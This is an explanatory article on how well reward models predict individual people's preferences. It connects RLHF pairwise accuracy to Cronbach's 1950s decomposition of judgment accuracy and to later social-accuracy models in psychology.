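# Average, group and individual accuracy: how well reward models predict a particular person's judgments

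## What a reward model predicts and what its accuracy score leaves out

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI response and returns a single number estimating how much people will like the response. Developers use reward models mainly to train chatbots. Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people two or more responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses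 more likely. Developers also use the scores without further training, by generating several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one.

Such a score can be based on the judgments of fairly few people. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. The contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, and the reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. Many of those prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what the customers had wanted. The finished model therefore predicted the contractors' preferences, and it predicted the customers' preferences only to the extent that the contractors had guessed well.

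### From choices to scores

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. If response $a$ has score $r_a$ and response $b$ has score $r_b$, then

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_a - r_b))}$$

Suppose $a$ scores 2 and the other response scores 1. The gap is 1, $\exp(-1)$ is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or a 73% chance that $a$ wins. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and a gap of zero would give 50%. Scores of 7 and 6 would also give 73%, because the formula depends only on the gap.

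Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks $a$ and 1.31 when the person picks $b$. If 73 people out of 100 pick $a$, the total penalty is smallest at a gap of ln(73/27), which is very close to 1, so the fitted gap reflects how the vote split.

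Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the person who judged them. Random guessing scores 50%. Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart the model's scores are, so a model that scores the preferred response slightly higher gets the same credit as one that scores it much higher.

Accuracy figures from different benchmarks are hard to compare, partly because the tasks differ. In most of *RewardBench 2*, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. The best model tested averaged 84.1% across six domains. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose questions with right and wrong answers because human preferences are subjective, and for safety prompts they tried to stay conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. This makes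 the benchmark a sensible test of whether a reward model can spot a false statement or a failure to follow instructions, but its scores are little help in judging whether the model can predict anyone's taste.

### One score for everybody

The formula has no term for the person who is choosing. The score depends only on the prompt and the response, so if $a$ scores above $b$, it does for everyone. When two people disagree about a pair, the model must be wrong about one of them. More data or a larger network won't fix this.

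*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the majority answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while picking an answer at random in proportion to its support leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this split would score the two answers only 0.04 apart, which is close to no preference, although every person in the example may have a strong one.

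They turn the example into a game in which a player tries to choose the response a user will prefer. Write $p(h)$ for the probability that person $h$ prefers $a$, and $\bar p$ for the average of $p(h)$ over people. A player who must choose before learning who the user is does best by following the majority, and succeeds with probability $\max(\bar p, 1-\bar p)$. A player who knows the user can choose the response that user is more likely to prefer, and succeeds with the average of $\max(p(h), 1-p(h))$. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, but the vote count doesn't determine how much larger it is. If 51% of people always prefer $a$ and 49% always prefer $b$, knowing the user raises the success rate from 51% to 100%. If instead every person picks $a$ 51% of the time, knowing the user doesn't raise it at all. The standard reward model learns the same reward gap of 0.04 between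 $a$ and $b$ in both populations.

Disagreement on this scale is common. Ouyang and colleagues found that two of the contractors who labeled the InstructGPT training data agreed 72.6% of the time. This agreement rate implies a rough ceiling on how accurately a model that ignores the person can predict a randomly chosen labeler's judgments. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair, the split would be about 84 to 16 and the ceiling would be 84%. If labelers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the ceiling would be 72.6%. So we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a reward model that scores 75% on data like these is near the limit of what it can do without information about the person, or nine points short of it.

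### The people-by-items table

A table can show the judgments, with one row per person and one column per item. An item is anything people judge, such as a survey question or an AI response to a prompt. In the invented example below, four people give scores out of ten to four responses to the same prompt.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
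| Ben | 10 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Chloe | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Dev | 5 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| **Item mean** | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The bottom row holds the item means, the average judgment of each item across people. A predictor tries to fill in the row of one person, the target person, without seeing it. The predictor can be a human, a reward model or a suitably prompted language model. If Dev is the target person, the predictor tries to predict 5, 9, 8 and 4, or at least to put the four items in the right order.

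A pooled model is one that developers train on everyone's preferences together, with no information about who is judging. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard pipeline as fitting one reward model to pooled judgments and then optimising against its single score. On this table, the best pooled model would learn the item means in the bottom row. Four responses make six pairs, so four people make 24 judgments to predict. The item means predict 22 of them correctly, an accuracy of 92%. Both errors are on judgments by Dev, who prefers Responses 2 and 3 to Response 1, while everyone else prefers Response 1 to both.

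A personalised model has predictions or outputs that depend on information about the individual user. That information might be a description of the user in the prompt, a few of the user's past choices, or a set of numbers learned for that user alone. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, built both kinds from the same language model and the same preference data, which came from PRISM, an earlier collection of ratings by 1,500 people. For the pooled version they trained on all the preferences with the names off. For the personalised version they also learned a short code for each participant, which the model receives ahead of the prompt. (These were chat models that they trained on the preferences directly, with no separate reward model in between, but the distinction is the same.)

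Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different tastes tend to ask different things, so even a pooled model can predict some of what a user wants from the wording of the prompt. Barreto and colleagues show that when users all agree, a personalised model has no advantage and will generally need more examples to reach the same error as a pooled one.

Real tables are missing many ratings, which makes all of this hard to study. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for preference data in which different groups of people had judged the same pairs. PRISM was unsuitable because only one participant took part in each conversation and no item has two ratings. HelpSteer2, another public dataset, doesn't record who gave which rating. MultiPref was suitable because it has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of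 the time. That looks much worse than the InstructGPT figure, but part of the difference may be because MultiPref's annotators could also call a tie.

The score also depends on whose judgments the model is compared with. Jha had three language models choose between the MultiPref responses, and all three agreed more with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts'. The same set of choices from one model matched the crowdworkers' majority 53.8% of the time and the experts' majority 46.9% of the time.

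### Equal accuracy from different information

Suppose two predictors each rank Dev's four responses. The first has learned only the item means, so it scores the responses 8, 7, 5 and 3. The second has learned only how Dev differs from the average, so it scores them −3, +2, +3 and +1, which is Dev's row minus the bottom row. Both predictors order four of Dev's six pairs correctly.

Both have a pairwise accuracy of 67%, but they make none of the same mistakes. The first is wrong on the two pairs where Dev's taste is unusual (Response 1 against 2, and 1 against 3). The second gets those right but is wrong on two pairs where Dev agrees with everyone else. Nobody would build the second predictor on purpose, but it illustrates that the 67% figure doesn't show which pairs a predictor gets wrong. The two sets of scores add up exactly to Dev's row, so each predictor contains just the information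 that the other lacks. The first is clearly better for a developer who wants one assistant that most people will like, but it adds nothing to the pooled model for a developer who wants an assistant that adapts to Dev.

Something similar happens in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark meant to test personalisation. It starts from users' questions, each with a list of criteria for what that user wanted from an answer. The language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that avoided them. Reward models then had to pick the answer that met the criteria, without any information about the user. The best model did so 75.94% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

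Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal and general criteria. In their example, one user's criteria included communication with a supervisor, and most people would also consider it good advice to have a proactive, structured conversation with one's boss. Their human ratings suggest another reason. Answers that broke the user's criteria also scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so a model that judged general quality well could use these differences even where the criteria were quite personal. When Gemini-3-Flash was given the user's criteria, its accuracy rose from 72–76%, depending on the subject area, to 97.8–99.1%.

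That gap of more than 20 points is probably larger than it would be with real users' choices. The same model wrote the answers in each pair to fit or violate a list and then sorted the pairs using that list, and people are seldom so consistent. Still, the lower figure shows that a model can be right about three quarters of the pairs on a test of personal preference without any information about the person.

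Psychologists met the same problem in the 1950s, when they measured how well people understand one another by having them predict someone else's answers. A good score could come from insight into that individual or just from knowing roughly how most people answer, and Lee Cronbach worked out how to separate the parts of the score. The word "judge" in those papers can confuse readers who know the AI literature. In psychology, the judge is the person who makes the predictions, and so corresponds to the reward model. In AI, Lambert uses the word for the person who compares two responses and whose preferences the reward model is supposed to predict, and engineers call a language model that does the comparing an "LLM-as-a-judge".

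## Cronbach's four components of accuracy

In the early 1950s psychologists often measured empathy with a questionnaire. Two people each described themselves on a personality inventory, and then one of them filled it in again, answering as they thought the other had. The closer these predictions came to the other person's answers, the higher the predictor scored on what studies variously called "empathy", "social sensitivity" or "diagnostic competence". Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, argued that nobody could interpret these scores. He wrote the analysis as a technical report at the University of Illinois and published it as a journal article in 1955. It is nearly all algebra that applies to any predictor, human or not.

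One warning sign was that the scores were unstable. Stone and Leavitt had people predict how several children would answer a fairly long test. People who did well on one child didn't reliably do well on another, with correlations of 0.30 at most. For a single child, though, scores on the two halves of the test agreed quite well, with a median correlation of 0.63. Stone and Leavitt traced this agreement to the predictors' liking for a particular child and their assumption that the child resembled them, neither of which people usually call empathy.

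Cronbach's larger complaint was that the score combined several largely unrelated things. For example, Rosalind Dymond had reported that people who predict others accurately are also the easiest to predict. This could reflect how people use the rating scale rather than their personalities. If some people use the scale in the ordinary way and others mark everything unusually high or low, the ordinary markers will make smaller errors when they predict others, and others will make smaller errors when they predict them. Cronbach pointed out that this would happen even if the predictor and the person being predicted had never met.

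Cronbach had the same worry about a study by Chowdhry and Newcomb, who asked members of groups to estimate what percentage of their group would agree with various attitude statements. Leaders' estimates were more accurate than other members'. Leaders may have known their group's opinions better, or they may just have used a more realistic range of percentages. Lorge and Diamond had shown that a reference point can help judges, especially the poorest ones, estimate how many people will pass each item on an ability test. At first, the poorest judges' estimates correlated 0.56 with the true pass rates, and the best judges' correlated 0.73. After all the judges were told the real difficulty of a few items, the correlations rose to 0.73 and 0.77.

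### Splitting the error

The derivation starts from the people-by-items table, with one table for the real ratings and another for the predictions. Write $x_{oi}$ for the rating that target person $o$ gave item $i$, and $y_{oi}$ for the predicted rating. The average of a person's row is $\bar x_o$, the average of an item's column is $\bar x_i$, and the average of the whole table is $\bar x$. Any rating is then a sum of four parts:

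$$x_{oi} = \bar x + (\bar x_o - \bar x) + (\bar x_i - \bar x) + x'_{oi}$$

The last part, $x'_{oi}$, is what remains after subtracting the other three. It is the person's particular reaction to that item, beyond the item's popularity and the person's tendency to rate high or low.

Suppose A rates two responses 9 and 3, and B rates them 5 and 3. The average of all four ratings is 5. A's average of 6 is 1 above that overall average, and the first response's average of 7 is 2 above it. A's rating of 9 is therefore 5 + 1 + 2 + 1, where the last 1 is the remainder. B's rating of 5 for the same response is 5 − 1 + 2 − 1.

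A pooled model would predict the same ratings for both people, 8 for the first response and 4 for the second. These predictions break down in the same way as the real ratings. They average 6, don't differ between people, and put the first response 2 above the average, so the prediction of 8 is 6 + 0 + 2 + 0. Subtracting each part of A's real rating from the matching part of the prediction splits the error of −1 into +1, −1, 0 and −1. The following table shows the result for all four ratings.

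| | Error | Elevation | Differential elevation | Stereotype accuracy | Differential accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first response | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| A, second response | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| B, first response | +3 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| B, second response | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Mean of squares** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In each row the four parts add up to the error. Their squares don't add up to the squared error in a single row (B's first response has a squared error of 9, while the squares of its parts add up to 3), but they do on average over the whole table. This is because squaring a sum also produces cross-products, such as differential elevation times differential accuracy, and these cancel. In the example that product is +1, −1, +1 and −1. The cancellation isn't luck. The differential elevation terms sum to zero over people, the stereotype terms sum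 to zero over items, and the differential accuracy terms sum to zero along every row and down every column, so every cross-product averages to nothing. For $N$ people and $k$ items, the mean squared error is therefore exactly

$$(\bar y - \bar x)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_o\big[(\bar y_o - \bar y) - (\bar x_o - \bar x)\big]^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_i\big[(\bar y_i - \bar y) - (\bar x_i - \bar x)\big]^2 + \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{o,i}\big(y'_{oi} - x'_{oi}\big)^2$$

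Cronbach summed the squared errors over items instead of averaging them, so his components are $k$ times as large, but the split is the same. He chose squared errors over absolute errors because the algebra is easier. On yes-or-no items, where an error can only be 0 or 1, squared and absolute errors are equal.

### What the four components measure

The names can be misleading because all four components measure error. The predictor in the example has a "stereotype accuracy" of 0, which means it makes no error on that component.

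Elevation is the gap between the average prediction and the average real rating. It is large when the predictor uses a different part of the scale from the people being predicted, for instance by reading "very much" as stronger than they do. Cronbach thought elevation was unlikely to reveal much about how people perceive others, and advised researchers to measure it separately or remove it.

Differential elevation is error about which people give high ratings overall and which give low ones. Its importance depends on the questionnaire. If every item asks about morale, a person's average measures their morale, so predicting the averages correctly identifies who has high morale. If the items are mixed, the average may reflect only a habit of agreeing with things.

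Stereotype accuracy measures error in predicting the items' relative popularity. "Stereotype" here means the predictor's idea of how the people in the table typically answer, not beliefs about nationalities or sexes. Cronbach inferred this idea by averaging a predictor's forecasts for many individuals. Researchers can also ask the predictor directly what members of a named group typically say, and Cronbach thought comparing the two methods would be valuable.

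Differential accuracy is error about each person's particular pattern of likes and dislikes. It comes closest to what most people would call understanding someone.

Later researchers mostly use other names. Kenny (2024), in *Glossary*, uses "stereotype accuracy" differently, to mean the match between a stereotype and a target's behavior. The later terms nearest to Cronbach's two are normative accuracy, which is success at predicting how the average person judges each item, and distinctive accuracy, which is success at predicting how one person departs from that average.

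The two elevation components can't affect a reward model's pairwise accuracy, because the same person judges both responses in a comparison and anything that raises or lowers all of that person's ratings cancels out. Errors in stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy affect it only when they are big enough to reverse the order of two responses. The predictor in the example forecasts 8 and 4 for everyone, and both A and B prefer the first response, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But it misses that A likes the first response far more than the second, while B's preference is fairly weak.

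### Correlation and spread

Elevation is a single difference between two averages, so there is nothing further to split. The other three components each compare two lists of deviations, one predicted and one real, and an error between two such lists can arise in two ways. The predictor can get the order wrong, or can get the order right and exaggerate or understate the differences. If the predicted deviations have standard deviation $s$, the real ones have standard deviation $\sigma$, and the correlation between them is $r$, then

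$$\text{error} = s^2 + \sigma^2 - 2rs\sigma$$

Cronbach computes $s$, $\sigma$ and $r$ over items for stereotype accuracy and over people for differential elevation. For differential accuracy, he computes them over people for one item at a time and then combines the items. With the elevation component, this makes seven separate aspects of a predictor's performance.

In the example, removing everything else leaves real reactions to the first response of +1 for A and −1 for B, so $\sigma$ is 1. The predictor treats A and B alike, so $s$ is 0 and the error is 1. Predicting the difference in the right direction and at its full size would give an error of 0. Predicting a difference of that size but with A and B reversed would give an error of 4, which is much worse than predicting no difference.

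Cronbach recommended that studies of empathy in the usual sense look only at the correlations for differential elevation and differential accuracy, since these reflect sensitivity to differences between people. The spread $s$ instead measures how different the predictor assumes people to be, whether or not the predictor knows who differs from whom.

This also explains some odd findings in the literature. Researchers had computed a second score, "assumed similarity", from how closely someone's predictions for others matched their own self-description. This score also contains the spread of the predictions. Norman and Ainsworth had reported many correlations between accuracy and assumed similarity, and Cronbach showed that the two scores would overlap even if people filled in both questionnaires at random.

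### How far to differentiate

The error formula has a practical consequence. Suppose a predictor's correlation is fixed by how much they know, but they are free to choose how strongly to distinguish between people. Differentiating the formula with respect to $s$ gives $2s - 2r\sigma$, which is zero when

$$s = r\sigma$$

So the error is smallest when the spread of the predictions equals the correlation $r$ times the spread $\sigma$ of the real ratings, and it is then $\sigma^2(1 - r^2)$. The predictions should vary as much as the real ratings only if the correlation is 1.

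With a correlation of 0.4 and a true spread of 1, predictions with the full spread have an error of 1 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.2, while treating everyone alike gives an error of 1.0. The lowest possible error is 0.16 + 1 − 0.32 = 0.84, at a spread of 0.4. A predictor with real information about how people differ can therefore do worse than one with none by predicting with the full spread. This happens whenever the spread of the predictions exceeds $2r\sigma$, here 0.8. Predicting with the full spread beats treating everyone alike only when the correlation is above 0.5, which is uncommon when one person judges another on slight acquaintance.

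Cronbach's example is a teacher estimating pupils' IQs. Even if the teacher knows that IQs have a standard deviation of about 16, the estimates should vary less than that unless the teacher is a perfect judge. If the estimates correlate 0.4 with the true IQs, their standard deviation should be 6.4. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is then 14.7 points, compared with 16 if the teacher gave every pupil the average and 17.5 if the estimates varied as much as the IQs.

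Cronbach's conclusion went against the educational advice of the time. His own textbook had told teachers to fit their methods to each pupil's pattern of readiness, not to the statistical average, and he now thought this advice needed qualifying. Teachers can judge past achievement in arithmetic fairly well, so they can sensibly give different pupils different assignments. They probably can't judge creative potential in art nearly as well, so a standard method designed for the typical pupil may do less harm there than a confident guess about each one.

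The rule also applies to a personalised reward model that starts from the item means and adds an adjustment for the user. If the adjustment correlates only weakly with the user's real departures from the average, it should be small. Strictly, the rule holds for squared error. Cronbach couldn't derive the best spread for other measures of error, though he expected a similar result. For pairwise accuracy, the size of the adjustment matters only relative to the gaps between item means. Too large an adjustment reverses some pairs that the pooled model ranks correctly.

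Some earlier evidence suggested that people differentiate too much. In a 1952 monograph on judging people's interests from their expressive behavior, N. L. Gage found that judges predicted a stranger's answers more accurately when they described the typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the stranger as an individual. Cronbach cited this as consistent with his rule. The judges presumably learned something from watching the stranger, but if they gave it too much weight (an excessive $s$), their predictions would get worse. However, they might equally have learned nothing useful or drawn the wrong conclusions, and an $r$ near zero would also produce Gage's result.

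Silkiner (1962), in *A Cross-Cultural Study of the Measurement, Determinants, and Effects of Stereotype Accuracy*, collected further evidence that sticking to the typical answer improves accuracy. Crow and others had found that training people to predict from a stereotype made them more accurate. Silkiner also cited Paul Meehl's review of twenty studies, in nineteen of which statistical predictions did at least as well as those of clinicians, counselors and social workers. Meehl's review is weaker support than it seems, because statistical formulas of this kind often use a good deal of information about the individual, such as test scores, and do better partly because they weight it sensibly. This fits Cronbach's rule about weighting, but it doesn't show that ignoring the individual is best.

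### Eight interviewers at Cornell

Cronbach demonstrated the analysis on data from a pilot study by Urie Bronfenbrenner and a colleague at Cornell University. Eight candidates for interviewer jobs each interviewed the other seven. After each interview, both people filled in a form about their own reactions and predicted what their partner had written. Cronbach used eight of the nineteen items, each with a four-point scale. One item measured how at ease the person had felt.

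The candidates predicted differences between items much better than differences between people. Correlations averaged about 0.7 for stereotype accuracy but were generally positive and low for differential elevation and differential accuracy. So after talking to each of their partners, the candidates had a fair idea of which reactions were common in these interviews but little idea of who had reacted unusually.

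Candidate 8 shows why it helps to separate correlation from spread. This person's predicted item averages correlated 0.92 with the real ones, but had a standard deviation of 0.76, compared with the real 0.44. Cronbach's formula turns this into an error of about 0.16 per item, only slightly better than the 0.19 from predicting the same average for all eight items. With the same correlation and the best spread, the error would have been only 0.03. Candidate 8 had an excellent grasp of the items' relative popularity but exaggerated the differences between them, and anyone looking at the stereotype accuracy component alone would have mistaken this for a poor grasp.

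The differential accuracy scores were misleading in a more important way. They were quite consistent across items, with a reliability of 0.73, but this consistency came from how much candidates assumed people differed, rather than from skill at reading individuals. Cronbach checked the two ingredients of the score separately. The spread of predictions had a reliability of 0.79, while the correlation, which measures whether the predictor knew who differed from whom, had a reliability of 0.18. Since most candidates couldn't tell who differed from whom, those who assumed large differences were consistently wrong, and those who assumed small ones looked perceptive by comparison.

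Cronbach called these numbers illustrative and warned against generalizing from eight people and eight items. He also simplified the analysis by averaging each person's reactions over all seven interviews, which discards any real differences in how the person felt with different partners. And he counted each person's self-description as a perfectly accurate prediction of themselves. This made one prediction in eight correct by definition, which tends to raise the correlations, so even the low correlations for judging individuals probably overstate accuracy somewhat.

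Cronbach also used these data to examine each predictor's implicit theory of personality, meaning their beliefs about which traits go together. Candidate number 3 predicted that the people who were most open about their feelings would be the least at ease, but in the real answers openness and ease went together. Someone with this belief who correctly notices that a partner is open will then make a wrong prediction about whether the partner is relaxed. Crow found something similar when he asked judges to predict two results from each patient's vocabulary test, the first word the patient would miss and the highest level the patient would reach. Judges tended to assume that the two went together. For five of ten patients, judges who were accurate on one were also significantly more accurate on the other, but for two patients they were significantly less accurate, because those patients' results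 didn't fit the assumption. So accuracy about an individual depends partly on having the right beliefs about which traits or tastes go together in people in general.

### Accuracy research after 1955

To improve studies of accuracy, Cronbach asked researchers to measure the components separately, ideally with two independent sets of items and target people, to find out which components were stable. Many psychologists stopped studying accuracy instead. Funder (1987), in *Errors and Mistakes*, describes a lively research tradition that came to "an abrupt and nearly complete halt". Jussim, in *Accuracy*, blames reviews from the 1950s for essentially ending research in the field for 30 years.

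Funder thinks the halt came from a misreading of Cronbach's article. The mathematics was difficult and many readers thought the problems couldn't be solved, but Cronbach only asked them to separate response habits from the part of a judgment that reflects real insight. Meanwhile, it was easier to give people artificial descriptions in a laboratory and study how they combined the information, because researchers didn't need to know what a real person was like. Funder argues that this work gradually became a literature about human error. Researchers compared people's judgments with a rule for how a rational person should judge, and many readers took deviations from the rule as proof that people misjudge one another in daily life, which the experiments hadn't tested.

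The halt was probably less abrupt than Funder's account suggests. Silkiner's thesis, written seven years after the article, describes a small group of psychologists who were using the components. Cline and Richards showed judges filmed interviews and concluded that much of the judges' accuracy came from implicit stereotypes rather than from reading the individual. Cline, who followed Cronbach's advice to analyze accuracy in more detail, found that stereotype accuracy explained much of the consistency in people's judgments. He suggested that researchers try to understand it instead of removing it to get a purer measure. Industrial psychologists also kept working on accuracy, as Funder notes. Hall, Schmid Mast and West, in *Accurate interpersonal perception*, add that research on recognizing emotions continued throughout. In their account, the study of accuracy in judging personality did stall,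 and researchers there adopted different methods only in the 1990s.

### Whether researchers need the components

Some psychologists accept Cronbach's algebra but deny that every study of accuracy has to use it. Jussim makes this case in a later chapter of *Accuracy*. He concedes that the components are informative. He once correctly predicted that the baseball player Mike Piazza would hit a home run with the bases loaded, which would be less impressive if he predicted home runs for Piazza every time, or for every batter. But he objects to the claim that researchers "must" separate the components before they can say anything about accuracy, and he points to successful research that never did. For example, researchers using Egon Brunswik's lens model study which visible cues people use to infer something they can't see, and whether those cues are reliable. Those using Funder's Realistic Accuracy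 Model study whether a person gave off relevant cues and whether the observer noticed and used them.

Jussim also argues that a simple correlation between predictions and real answers removes many of the artifacts that worried Cronbach. It does remove elevation and spread, because a correlation doesn't change when someone shifts or stretches all the predictions. It also removes stereotype accuracy when computed across people on a single item, since the item's popularity is the same for everyone, but not when computed across items for a single person. In the earlier table of four people, the item means alone correlate at 0.94 with Ana's ratings, so a predictor who had never heard of her could score that high by giving them.

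Defenders of componential analysis regard it as compatible with the other approaches. Jussim cites a 2006 review of componential methods by David Kenny, Tessa West and colleagues for the point that researchers can run a lens-model analysis, or one based on Funder's model, component by component. The dispute is therefore about which conclusions require separating the components. Total error is enough to show how close a predictor's answers come to the truth. But anyone who claims that the predictor understands particular people needs the separate components to rule out the possibility that its answers only reflect what people are like on average.

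Separating stereotype accuracy from differential accuracy also requires ratings from more than one target person per item. Hall and colleagues praise emotion research because its studies usually include several target people and often several emotions, which lets researchers check whether someone is good at reading people in general or only particular people. With a single target person, this check is impossible because that person's ratings are also the item means, so stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy become the same number. The PRISM preference data have the same problem because they contain only one rating per item.

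## Knowing the average person and knowing this person

In a round-robin design, everyone in a group judges everyone else, which avoids the problem of having a single target person. Kenny (2020), in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, explains the social relations model, which he uses for such data. It treats one person's judgment of another as an overall average plus three effects. The perceiver effect is how much higher or lower this person rates others than most people do. The target effect is how much higher or lower people in general rate the person being judged. The relationship effect is what remains, the perceiver's particular view of that target.

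Kenny's example is a music fan, Dave, who thinks Beyoncé is talented. In the invented ratings below, three fans score three singers out of ten, and the overall average is 6.

| | Beyoncé | Cher | Tiny Tim | Perceiver effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 10 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Rory | 6 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Mia | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| **Target effect** | +2 | 0 | −2 | |

Dave's 10 for Beyoncé is 6 + 1 + 2 + 1, so he rates her one point higher than his generosity and her reputation would predict. His 6 for Cher is 6 + 1 + 0 − 1, which is slightly unfavorable from someone as generous as Dave, even though it looks neutral. The arithmetic is the same as Cronbach's, with singers in place of items.

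Kenny judges the importance of each effect by how much it varies. The nine ratings have a variance of 4. Target effects contribute two thirds of it, and perceiver and relationship effects contribute a sixth each, so these fans mostly agree about who is talented. In preference data, the user is the perceiver and the AI response is the target. A pooled model can learn only the target effects. Perceiver effects cancel when a user compares two responses, so only the relationship effects are left for a personalised model to learn. If each user rates each response once, those effects also contain noise, which is whatever would change if the user rated the response again.

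Mixing the effects can hide a real finding. In 1980 Kenny and William Nasby asked whether people like those who like them, and found surprisingly little support for this in earlier studies. They then separated how much people like others in general from how much they like a particular person. The correlation between generally liking others and being generally liked averaged about zero. But when someone particularly liked one person, that person tended to particularly like them back.

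### The social accuracy model

The social relations model describes impressions but doesn't test whether they are right. Testing accuracy also requires a measure of what the target person is like, usually the person's own answers to the same questions, sometimes averaged with ratings from friends or family. The psychologist Jeremy Biesanz combined Kenny's approach with Cronbach's in the social accuracy model. In this model, the perceiver is the predictor and rates each target person on many traits. A regression then measures how closely those ratings follow the average person's answers and how closely they follow the ways the target differs from that average.

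Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, used the model on 547 students who met in small groups and talked one-on-one for two or three minutes. After each conversation, the students rated their partner on 24 personality items. With $y_{poi}$ for predictor $p$'s rating of target person $o$ on item $i$, $x_{oi}$ for the target's real score and $\bar x_i$ for the item mean, the basic equation is

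$$y_{poi} = b_0 + b_1\,\bar x_i + b_2\,(x_{oi} - \bar x_i) + e_{poi}$$

The last term is the part of the rating that the equation doesn't explain. The slope $b_1$ measures normative accuracy, or how strongly the ratings follow the average profile. A profile is one person's scores across all items, like a row in the people-by-items table. The slope $b_2$ measures distinctive accuracy, or how strongly the ratings follow the target's departures from that average. Cronbach's differential accuracy is slightly narrower, because he also removes any tendency the target has to score high or low on everything.

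Borkenau and Leising (2016), in *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, invent a man called Tim who scores 5 for laziness, 7 for self-assurance and 7 for friendliness on scales from 0 to 9. The average person scores 3, 6 and 8, so Tim differs from the average by +2, +1 and −1. Someone who knows what people are generally like but nothing about Tim would predict 3, 6 and 8, which gives a normative slope of 1 and a distinctive slope of 0. Someone who also picks up half of each difference would predict 4, 6.5 and 7.5, which raises the distinctive slope to 0.5. For perfect predictions, both slopes are 1. The distinctive slope is negative if someone thinks Tim is unusually hard-working and friendly, when he is lazier and less friendly than average.

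A higher slope doesn't always mean better predictions. In Cronbach's notation, the distinctive slope is $rs/\sigma$, the correlation times the ratio of the predicted spread to the real one, so spreading the predictions out more can raise the slope without improving the correlation. With a correlation of 0.4, predictions with the same spread as the real judgments have a slope of 0.4, while the predictions with the smallest squared error, which follow Cronbach's rule $s = r\sigma$, have a slope of $r^2$, or 0.16. A researcher who wants to measure how much information a predictor has about individuals should therefore look at the correlation as well.

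There is also more than one way to write the regression. Kenny defines normative accuracy as how well the average profile predicts the ratings once the target's real scores are held constant. That corresponds to replacing the departure $x_{oi} - \bar x_i$ in the equation with the raw score $x_{oi}$. Rearranging gives

$$y_{poi} = b_0 + (b_1 - b_2)\,\bar x_i + b_2\,x_{oi} + e_{poi}$$

The distinctive slope is unchanged, but the normative slope is now $b_1 - b_2$. A perfect predictor scores 1 for normative accuracy in the first version and 0 in the second. In the second version, the normative slope falls as the predictor becomes more accurate about individuals, even if it is just as accurate about the average person as before.

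### Good judges and good targets

The model adds to Cronbach's analysis by letting both slopes vary across predictors, target people and particular pairings of the two. Researchers can then ask whether some people judge others more accurately and whether some are easier to judge.

Differences between predictors seem to be small. Borkenau and Leising report that people generally notice what is distinctive about others, but that attempts to identify the characteristics of a good judge of personality haven't replicated. Similarly, the candidates in Cronbach's Cornell data showed no consistent skill at telling who differed from whom. *Reassessing the good judge of personality* (2019) offers a possible reason. In four large samples, the characteristics expected of good judges predicted accuracy when the people being judged were easy to read, since skill at noticing cues is of little use if a person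 gives none.

Differences between targets are easier to find. In *The role of adjustment in accurate interpersonal impressions* (2009), the psychologist Lauren Human reports a series of studies in which new acquaintances and close peers saw well-adjusted people with more distinctive accuracy. Well-adjusted people also judged others with higher normative accuracy. Borkenau and Leising suggest that well-adjusted people may give others better cues to their more private experiences.

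The pairing of two people also affects how they rate each other. Rogers (*The "Good Dyad"*, 2015) filmed 77 people in 437 three-minute conversations with strangers. When a conversation went well and the two people were engaged and attracted to each other, they rated each other more normatively. Distinctive accuracy depended more on the two people's stable characteristics.

A personalised assistant's reward model could have low average accuracy across users because it predicts everyone's judgments slightly badly, or because it predicts most people's well and a few people's very badly. A developer would need to compare its accuracy for different users to know which.

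### Why two strangers' profiles correlate

Many studies measure how well a predictor knows someone by correlating the predicted profile with the real one. In *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, Furr (2008) warns that such a correlation overlaps with normativeness, the degree to which a profile resembles the average one, so two profiles can be similar because both are close to average.

To see how large the effect can be, add an invented woman, Anna, who is hard-working and very friendly.

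| | Lazy | Self-assured | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
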